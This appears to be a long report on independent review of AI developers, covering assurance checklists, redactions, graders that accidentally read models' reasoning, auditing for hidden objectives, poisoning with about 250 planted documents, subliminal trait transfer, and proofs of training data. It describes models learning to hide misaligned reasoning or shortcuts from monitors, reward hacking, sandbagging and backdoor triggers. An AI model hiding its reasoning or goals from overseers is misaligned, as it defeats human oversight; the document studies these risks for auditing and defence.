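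Released models could not have shown the trend in o3. An outsider might have found that o3 cheats more than an older OpenAI model, but the two would differ in pre-training data, size, graders and safety training, any of which could explain the difference. Checkpoints from one run share a starting model and differ mostly in how much reinforcement learning they have had. OpenAI also gave the released o3 safety training, which could have changed or concealed the disposition. The coding-style tests also required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, which nobody could make with only query access.

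Outsiders with enough computing power can still use the method on open-weight models, as the tests of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 show. These tests measure how strongly a finished model defers to its grader, but not when it began to do so. An evaluator could repeat the whole experiment on the K2 team's checkpoints to find out whether the trend in o3 also appears in a model with very different graders.

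## Reviewing the developer's own evidence

Researchers could trace the trend in o3 because OpenAI let them work on its checkpoints. More often, a developer gives a reviewer written answers, internal figures and interviews with staff, and lets the reviewer publish only part of what they learn. The reviewer then judges evidence that the developer selected, and readers can't see all the evidence behind the reviewer's conclusion.

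### The assurances behind METR's GPT-5 evaluation

In 2025 METR spent three weeks testing whether the reasoning version of GPT-5 could greatly speed up AI research, sabotage it, or survive on its own outside OpenAI's control. According to OpenAI's system card, METR found that the model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person around 2 hours 15 minutes, in line with the existing trend. METR also used a second model to search the written reasoning from 789 runs for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and found no clear evidence of it.

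These results would mean little if training had taught the model to hide its abilities or intentions. METR had not seen the training, so it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. The system card summarises some of the answers.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or make METR's results misleading | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant abilities, and put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
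| The model is not suddenly much better at sandbagging or sabotage | Its abilities fit the trend in training compute, and there is no particular reason to think its reasoning is harder to monitor |
| METR's results match what OpenAI's researchers know | OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts them, and of no technique that drastically improves performance |

METR could check a little of what OpenAI told it, because its own measurements also fitted the trend. It relied on OpenAI's word for the claims about training. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the test results were not misleading.

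The public saw only a summary. Sato, who answered readers' questions about METR's report, wrote that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but that no redaction affected the conclusions. The specific language matters because a phrase like "no direct training pressure" does not rule out indirect pressure. Rewarding a model's final answers, for example, can also change how it reasons.

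For its next OpenAI evaluation, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR stated more bluntly that it had not independently verified OpenAI's assurances and was assuming they were true. It had little time to verify them. It sent its questions on 5 November 2025, received the most critical answers on 10 November, and gave OpenAI a draft report four days later.

### How much an assurance is worth

A developer can give a false assurance without lying, because it may not know what happened in its own training runs. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) prints a checklist of assurances in full, though not the answers. One item was that Claude Opus 4 had never received a negative reward for writing about scheming, deception or other misaligned behaviour in its reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked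 for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

The value of an assurance therefore depends on how the developer knows. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that some of a developer's graders could read the model's reasoning. If none could, the developer would almost certainly say so. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much that assurance should reassure the reviewer.

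| Basis for the developer's answer | Chance of "no" if no grader could read the reasoning | Chance of "no" if some could | Remaining probability that some could |
|---|---|---|---|
| General belief about how its training works | 99% | 70% | 7% |
| An automatic scan of every training run | 99% | 5% | 0.6% |

Asking "How did you check?" can thus be worth more than adding another ten items to the checklist.

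METR also tried to test Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies in it. If three in ten of the relevant employees knew of a problem and would mention it, one interview would have a 30% chance of revealing it, and eight would have a 94% chance. METR also asked Anthropic to make the checklist available internally so that employees could review the answers. This safeguard takes little effort, but it only works if employees read the answers and feel free to object.

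### Graders that could read the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers and reviewers read it for signs that a model is cheating or deceiving them. If a grader penalizes suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing them while still acting on them.

Outsiders find it very hard to tell whether a developer has accidentally trained against a model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised Anthropic for such mistakes and applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding them. OpenAI later built a system to detect the problem automatically, scanned its past training runs, and found that graders had read the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models.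 For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader graded 1.5% of the trajectories, or recorded attempts at tasks.

OpenAI concluded that accidentally letting graders read its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning had probably done little damage, and sent Redwood Research an early draft of its analysis. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) describes two lines of evidence. First, letting the graders read the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave. Second, OpenAI's score for how well a monitor can understand a model from its reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

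Redwood considered this moderately strong evidence, because it rules out a large and obvious effect. A small effect could still matter. Redwood imagines that the model mentions a hidden, power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, that the grader marks it down in those and nowhere else, and that the model learns to stop mentioning the goal. The share of all trajectories involved would be:

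1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 1.5 × 10^−5

That is 15 trajectories in a million. (Redwood's review prints the product as 1.5 × 10^−4, which is ten times too high.)

OpenAI's first line of evidence could not detect something so rare. It compared a grader that could read the reasoning with one that couldn't, and they agreed about as often as two graders that both couldn't read it but had slightly different prompts. Redwood thinks the two graders without access to the reasoning might plausibly disagree 3% of the time. If so, the comparison could not rule out that reading the reasoning changes 1% of scores, let alone 0.1%. The monitorability score might not reveal the change either, since the rest of the model's reasoning would look the same.

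Whether 15 trajectories in a million are enough to change a model depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, so this share would be about 150 million tokens. Redwood suggests that the scaled-down amount could still exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly models learn to hide their reasoning. The misprint makes that comparison look ten times stronger than it is, but outsiders can't calculate the correct figure because OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. Redwood calls that scale the most important fact missing from OpenAI's post.

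OpenAI had partly addressed this by deliberately training models with graders that put pressure on their reasoning. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident did in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood found this compelling for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but doubted that the result would extend to rare mentions of misaligned goals, which training might suppress at a different speed.

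### Three ways to treat missing evidence

OpenAI staff told Redwood that the imagined scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood considered three ways a reviewer could handle such a claim.

| Reading | How the reviewer treats missing evidence | Redwood's verdict on OpenAI's post |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the best | It probably supports the developer | Very reasonable |
| Ignore undefended evidence | It counts for nothing either way | A bit worse, because OpenAI sometimes says that something is fine without showing why |
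| Assume the worst | The developer may have left out whatever would hurt its case | Not convincing at all |

Redwood mostly used the middle reading. It largely agreed with OpenAI and judged that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying the models. It estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had made the models stop mentioning power-seeking goals or similar things.

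All three verdicts are useful to readers because the difference between the first and the last shows how much depends on trusting the developer. OpenAI disclosed a mistake that nobody outside would have found, which is one reason not to assume the worst here. But a company might also disclose a mistake because it has a reassuring analysis of it, and keep quiet about mistakes it can't explain away.

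Redwood's questions also improved the public evidence. Redwood had struggled to evaluate key claims in the draft, and OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing. Such improvements can make a review worthwhile even if the reviewer concludes that the developer was right.

### Similar accidents at Anthropic and Google

At Anthropic, a technical error let graders read the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that someone who inspected the exact text sent to graders in 100 random episodes would probably have caught the larger error, provided they knew what to look for. The arithmetic supports this, assuming that episodes are independent and that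 the inspector recognises every exposed one:

| Share of episodes in which graders could read the reasoning | Chance that 100 random checks include at least one |
|---|---|
| 8% (Anthropic's larger error) | More than 99.9% |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier error in Opus 4.6) | 1% |

To detect rarer errors, Redwood proposes changing only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and checking whether the grader's score changes. A computer can run this test on huge numbers of attempts. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours of someone's time, and that setting up a fairly reliable process to prevent it would have taken a couple of weeks.

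The recurrence is evidence of a weak process, since Anthropic already knew about the first error when it found the second. It is weaker evidence of general carelessness. Redwood notes that Anthropic's case that its models are safe did not rely much on their written reasoning, and expects that the company takes more care over the parts that matter most to that case.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Afterward, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is much more direct evidence of harm than anyone has published about the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

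### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most extensive published review of a single developer ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the review and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic also provided internal data, including metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage of METR's report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

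METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

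METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of improvement has doubled, then by this estimate it would have risen only about 1.2-fold without AI. METR was very uncertain about this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

Interviews and staff surveys need careful handling even when everyone is honest. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff in informal polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the training run, and the result may be useless.

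Inside access was particularly useful for comparing Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making the company's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more reassuring than the evidence behind it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models were low at the time, but found it plausible that the models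 had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. By contrast, anyone can use the published figures to repeat METR's later analysis of OpenAI's loss curve.

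Anthropic also influenced what METR investigated. Partway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on the subject, so the decision doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But developers who can cancel checks will probably cancel more of the ones they expect to go badly, and the remaining checks will make them look better than they are.

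Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and its agreement with Anthropic is stronger evidence because it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey the report cited was too small and too coarsely worded.

### Curation and annotation

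METR investigated the speed of research and did not assess the quality of Anthropic's training data. Faster improvement is compatible with good or bad annotation, and METR's figures would not help anyone work out why a model gives bad answers to questions about Bengali law.

No published inside review seems to have examined curation or annotation in any depth. METR's list of its publications up to November 2026 includes reviews of sabotage risk, automated research and the systems that monitor AI agents inside companies, but no title about curation or annotation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but it assessed the risk that AI agents inside those companies might go rogue. The 2025 sabotage review came a little closer, because in it METR suggested that Anthropic try removing discussions of scheming strategies from its pre-training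 data. However, Anthropic redacted the technical details of how it filters that data.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute access to models, classifiers and training data to test how well the models resist attacks by malicious hackers. Such testing might not reveal other problems with the training data, such as a near absence of Bengali text.

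METR's method would transfer fairly easily. For the Bengali case, a reviewer could ask the developer to confirm these assumptions:

- No filter removed a much larger share of Bengali pages than of English pages of similar quality.
- The people who compared legal answers in Bengali could read Bengali and had legal training.
- No grader for factual questions gave a wrong answer as much credit as declining.
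- Nobody at the company knows of a serious fault in the Bengali data that the reviewer has not heard about.

The reviewer would then ask how the developer had checked each item, and separately ask the people who ran the filters and managed the annotators the same questions. The last item is the easiest to confirm without checking carefully, so it would be the best one to raise in interviews.

### Payment and control over publication

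METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free tokens. It gets its funding elsewhere, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months.

A reviewer can still depend on a developer in other ways. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. This dependence is harder to fix than one person's conflict of interest, because reviewers need access to do their work.

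Control over publication has varied between reviews:

| Review | Developer's rights | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | OpenAI had to approve the text, and could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review |
| Anthropic's sabotage report (2025) | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication | Anthropic made no changes |
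| Research speed at Anthropic (2026) | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) described an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material. But because of OpenAI's legal rights, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

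The 2026 agreement with Anthropic led to far more redaction, but it gave METR the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. Without that right, readers of a favourable report can't tell whether the developer removed an unfavourable part. An evaluator negotiating access should probably insist on this right above all, because granting it doesn't require the developer to reveal any secrets.

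### Why developers want confidentiality

Anthropic said it made the 2026 redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument is partly commercial and partly about safety, because anyone who worries about AI advancing too quickly has a reason not to publish methods for advancing it.

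In 2025 Anthropic had given the risk of misuse as another reason for redacting evidence, and METR agreed with that year's redactions. They were small, Anthropic marked each one in the text, and METR judged that publishing the details would plausibly help competitors while adding little to transparency or safety. METR asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence about differences between its models, and Anthropic added a summary to the public version. Such a summary is often a good compromise. For example, a competitor would learn little from being told that a filter removed 40% of Bengali pages, but could learn a lot from the filter's code.

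Developers also have to consider whether a reviewer can keep secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably want to show its most valuable data to a reviewer only on its own machines.

Technical arrangements can reduce how much a developer and an outside evaluator have to reveal to each other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Gemini by AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. After both sides approved the code, AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model weights went into a secure computing environment that Google hosted, so Google never saw the questions and AVERI never saw the weights. The arrangement did not solve the problem of publication, since AVERI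 gave its report to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score.

Mowshowitz favours having Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted evidence. Elected officials could then check METR's conclusions, and if Congress kept the details secret, competitors would not learn them. This would not help the public directly.

### Assurance levels and hired auditors

Readers need a way to distinguish a three-week evaluation that relies on the developer's assurances from a deeper investigation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which range from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

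The levels would stop a developer from describing every kind of outside review as "independently audited". But they measure only how much confidence an audit deserves, so a reader interested in data quality would also need to know which parts of training the audit covered. An auditor could investigate a company's security thoroughly without ever opening an annotation guideline.

Six companies have pledged to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Unlike METR, these auditors would be paid by the companies they judge, as financial auditors are. This makes long investigations easier to fund, but it gives auditors a reason to keep the client happy. The terms of the contracts will matter more than the number of companies that sign them, especially whether an auditor can choose its own samples, publish an unfavourable conclusion, and disclose that the company cancelled a check.

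## Inspecting training data and records directly

A reviewer who relies on interviews and documents learns what a developer's staff know about the training data. With access to the data, the reviewer can count pages in Bengali, search for a particular legal handbook and read the comparisons that annotators made. These checks can directly settle whether something is in the data and how much of it there is. Finding a fault that nobody suspects is harder. To measure how much access to the data helps, researchers have planted faults in models and compared how well auditors with different access found them.

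### Audits with and without the training data

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, a form of reward hacking, and to conceal it. Four teams who didn't know the goal then tried to find it. Three of them succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). The team that failed could only query the model, while a successful team had its weights and training data, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

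Four teams are too few to prove much. If one team was going to fail regardless of its access, there was a one-in-four chance it would be the team with only query access. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of the data from the benefit of the weights.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a version of the game that researchers can repeat, because AI agents replace the human teams. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Searching the training data by meaning and using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, were key to finding the goal. The success rates may be too high, because Anthropic developed the agents on the same game.

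*AuditBench*, by contrast, tested an auditing agent that never saw the training data. The agent investigated 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% using the best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text. No tool that read the model's internal activity did as well. Some of the best tools worked by drawing out traces of the training data. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When a tool made it write the user's side of a conversation, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

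Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested the value of the data more directly. Their agent had to decide whether someone had fine-tuned a model for harmful purposes. They ran it on eight harmful models and five harmless ones, and chose harmful datasets that would pass basic content filters.

| What the agent could use | Harmful models caught at a 1% false positive rate |
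|---|---|
| Queries to the model, before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| A standard test of harmful answers | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The data and queries | 20.3% |
| The data, queries and a test adapted to what the data revealed | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

A positive result from queries alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, so it would raise an evaluator's suspicion from 30% to only 38%. A positive result from the data alone would raise it to 91%. The data was especially useful for deciding what to ask, because some of the models misbehaved only when a request took a particular form. The agent could learn that form from the training examples but would probably not have guessed it.

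A few false alarms can change the exact percentages a lot. Egler and colleagues measured the false positive rate on 100 audits of the five harmless models, so a rate of 1% means a single false alarm. One combination of four tools caught 4.2% of the harmful models at a 1% false positive rate, but 59.5% at 5%.

More queries can sometimes make up for shallower access. Goyal and colleagues found that queries and computing power mattered more than access to internals for estimating how differently a small classifier treated two groups. But access to internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted the classifier's response to a different input. An evaluator who trusts the developer's answers can therefore accept shallower access than one who doesn't.

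### How many documents to read

An agent can summarise an entire fine-tuning dataset, but nobody can read all of a frontier model's pre-training data. The evaluator has to read a random sample instead, and the rule of three gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of including at least one faulty document.

| Share of documents with the fault | Documents to read | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
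| 1% (a badly set filter, for example) | 300 | 5 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | About 3 months of full-time work |
| 250 documents in 10 billion | 120 million | About 1,000 years of full-time work |

Ten billion documents of 1,500 tokens each would make 15 trillion tokens, about as many as the largest K2 model trained on.

If an evaluator finds one bad page in a sample of 300, the true share of bad pages could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%, so the finding doesn't establish that a filter failed. With 3,000 pages, the evaluator could estimate a true share of 1% to within about 0.4 percentage points.

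A random sample of the whole dataset is also a poor way to study a small part of it. If Bengali makes up 0.1% of documents, 300 random documents have a 74% chance of including none in Bengali. The evaluator should draw a separate sample from the Bengali documents, and another from the Bengali documents that the filter discarded. Reading only what the filter kept would not reveal that it had wrongly removed good documents.

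Suppose the evaluator reads 300 discarded pages each in Bengali and English, and judges 45% of the Bengali pages and 15% of the English pages to be good. The 30-point difference, with a margin of error of about 7 points, is strong evidence that the filter treats Bengali worse. The reading takes about ten hours, but the developer must have kept its discarded pages or be able to run the filter again.

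If the developer trained on some documents ten times and others once, the evaluator should sample positions in the training sequence, so that repeated documents count in proportion to their use. The evaluator, not the developer, should choose the random numbers used to draw the sample.

### Poisoned documents

Reading a random sample of the training data is a poor way to find data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents. At every size, about 250 of these documents were enough to make a model misbehave when a certain phrase appeared and act normally otherwise, while 100 were too few. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up only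 0.00016% of its training tokens.

The result is good evidence that, for models up to 13 billion parameters, an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, a requirement that would have made larger models safer. However, frontier models are much larger, and the planted behaviour in the main experiments was simply to produce nonsense. Further training on clean data also somewhat weakened a similar planted behaviour.

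A language model could read the documents instead of a person, but false alarms would be a problem. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents, it would raise about 120,000 false alarms in a sample of 120 million that contained about three planted documents. Searching the whole dataset for odd phrases that recur in unrelated places might work better, if the planted documents share something a program can count.

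### Traits that leave no visible trace

Subliminal learning is harder to catch than poisoned data because every document can look harmless, whereas a reader may notice something wrong in a poisoned document. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the "student", on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with harmful tendencies passed those on too.

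Gisler and colleagues found that ordinary sentences can also pass a trait from a teacher model to a student. They had a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and a second model checked that the meaning stayed the same. Students trained on the paraphrases preferred dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was almost as large (18 points) when the sentences insulted dolphins.

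Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced subliminal learning in a Qwen model but found almost none in a Ministral model. They also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from a neutral teacher's. It barely beat chance, with an AUC of 0.53, though a more powerful classifier might do better. The teacher and student usually have to be closely related for the effect to occur. When *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer from an OLMo model to a Qwen model, the student's preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not rise.

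Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious challenge in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In the open-weight models they studied, subliminal learning was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained every weight. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only about 13% without a system prompt. If the LoRA result holds generally, subliminal learning is a smaller worry for developers that train all of a model's weights. The result doesn't settle the matter for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

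Whether an evaluator can detect such a trait depends partly on the trait. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) removed a company's name from what the student learned to predict, but the student still came to give such names an average probability of 40%. A scan of the finished model for unusually likely words can catch this. Students also picked up a tendency to flatter users, at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it.

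For synthetic data, an evaluator should ask for records of which model wrote each part and under what instructions, then test that model. This is more promising than reading the text and takes much less work.

Researchers are also developing ways to predict what a dataset will teach a model before anyone trains on it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) looks inside a model for concepts that separate the preferred answers in a preference dataset from the rejected ones, so that people can decide which of those concepts the model should learn. An evaluator could use this method to check whether annotators rewarded flattery. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicts unintended behaviours from a model's internal response to the data. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it assesses the dataset as a whole, so it can't identify which examples are responsible.

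### Checking that the data shown are the data used

A developer could show an evaluator a cleaner dataset than the one it trained on. As a simple precaution, the developer can publish a hash of the dataset before training. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so a match shows that the data has stayed the same, but not that the developer trained on it.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a fuller check called proof-of-training-data:

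1. The developer hashes every document and combines the hashes into one number, called a seed.
2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents. This makes it very hard to construct a false dataset later that would lead to the same finished model.
3. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training.
4. The evaluator receives the data, code and checkpoints, and measures the loss on a sample of documents from each segment of training. A model predicts documents unusually well just after training on them, so the loss should dip at the right checkpoint.
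5. The evaluator repeats the training for a few segments and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints. Hardware adds small random differences, so the weights should be close but not identical.

The measure in the fourth step is the average loss on held-out documents minus the loss on the document being tested. Suppose held-out documents average 3.00 throughout, while documents from the tenth segment average 3.00 before the model trains on that segment and 2.96 afterward. The average measure for those documents then rises from 0 to 0.04 across the tenth segment, as expected. It should not rise this way if the developer never trained on them.

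Testing 1% of the documents takes about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting the repeated segments. For a run of 7 × 10^25 operations, that would occupy 1,000 chips for about 26 days. Choi and colleagues tried the method on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters.

Repeating a segment of training can reveal that the developer added undisclosed data, but only if the evaluator picks a segment that contains some. If 300 of 1,000 segments contain extra data, repeating 10 at random has a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If only one segment does, the chance is 1%. A sudden jump in the weights can point to a suspicious segment, but a modest addition may not cause one, so the evaluator could miss 250 poisoned documents or a pirated book. Repeating segments also doesn't cover reinforcement learning,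 where the model generates much of its own data during training.

A second approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove to an evaluator that a calculation is correct without revealing the inputs. The developer commits to the data and starting weights, trains the model, and generates a proof that it computed each update from them using the declared method. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and *VeriLoRA* (2025) apply this to fine-tuning, where there is much less to prove than in pre-training.

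Proving a full training run takes a great deal of computation. *zkDL* (2023) reports proving each update in less than a second for a network with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that another system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes per update on a small image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 updates would take nearly three years. A second party could instead repeat the whole run, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes, but for a frontier model this would roughly double the cost of training.

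Liang and colleagues consider proofs of full training impractical for large language models with current techniques, and instead prove a finished model's loss on a chosen text. The developer commits to the weights, the evaluator then chooses the text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking took less than half a second. A complete version would let outsiders verify a loss like those OpenAI published without trusting the company, but it would provide no evidence about which data the model trained on.

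With secure hardware, the evaluator relies on a signature from the chip instead of a mathematical proof. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The developer loads the training program and data into a protected area, and the chip computes their hashes. When training ends, the chip signs a record that links these hashes to the finished weights, and the evaluator checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. The evaluator has to trust the manufacturer, and a developer that owns the chips has many opportunities to tamper with them.

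| Method | Cost | Largest model tried | Main ways it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | About 1.3% of training compute, plus repeated segments | 1 billion parameters | Small additions, small edits to the weights, reinforcement learning |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | Under a second to 15 minutes per update on small networks | About 10 million parameters | Too slow for large models; a developer may have used data it never committed to |
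| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's loss | About 2 minutes for the main operations | 13 billion parameters | Doesn't cover the training data |
| Secure hardware | Protected chips throughout the cluster | Gemini, in AVERI's test, which involved no training | Stolen keys, flawed chips |

These methods verify which data or model a developer used, but not whether the data was good. If annotators preferred answers that cited repealed tenancy law, a valid proof would confirm that the developer trained on those preferences. Someone still has to read a sample of the data to judge its quality. Verification makes that reading more trustworthy, because once a developer has committed to its data, the evaluator can choose documents at random and the developer can't substitute better ones.
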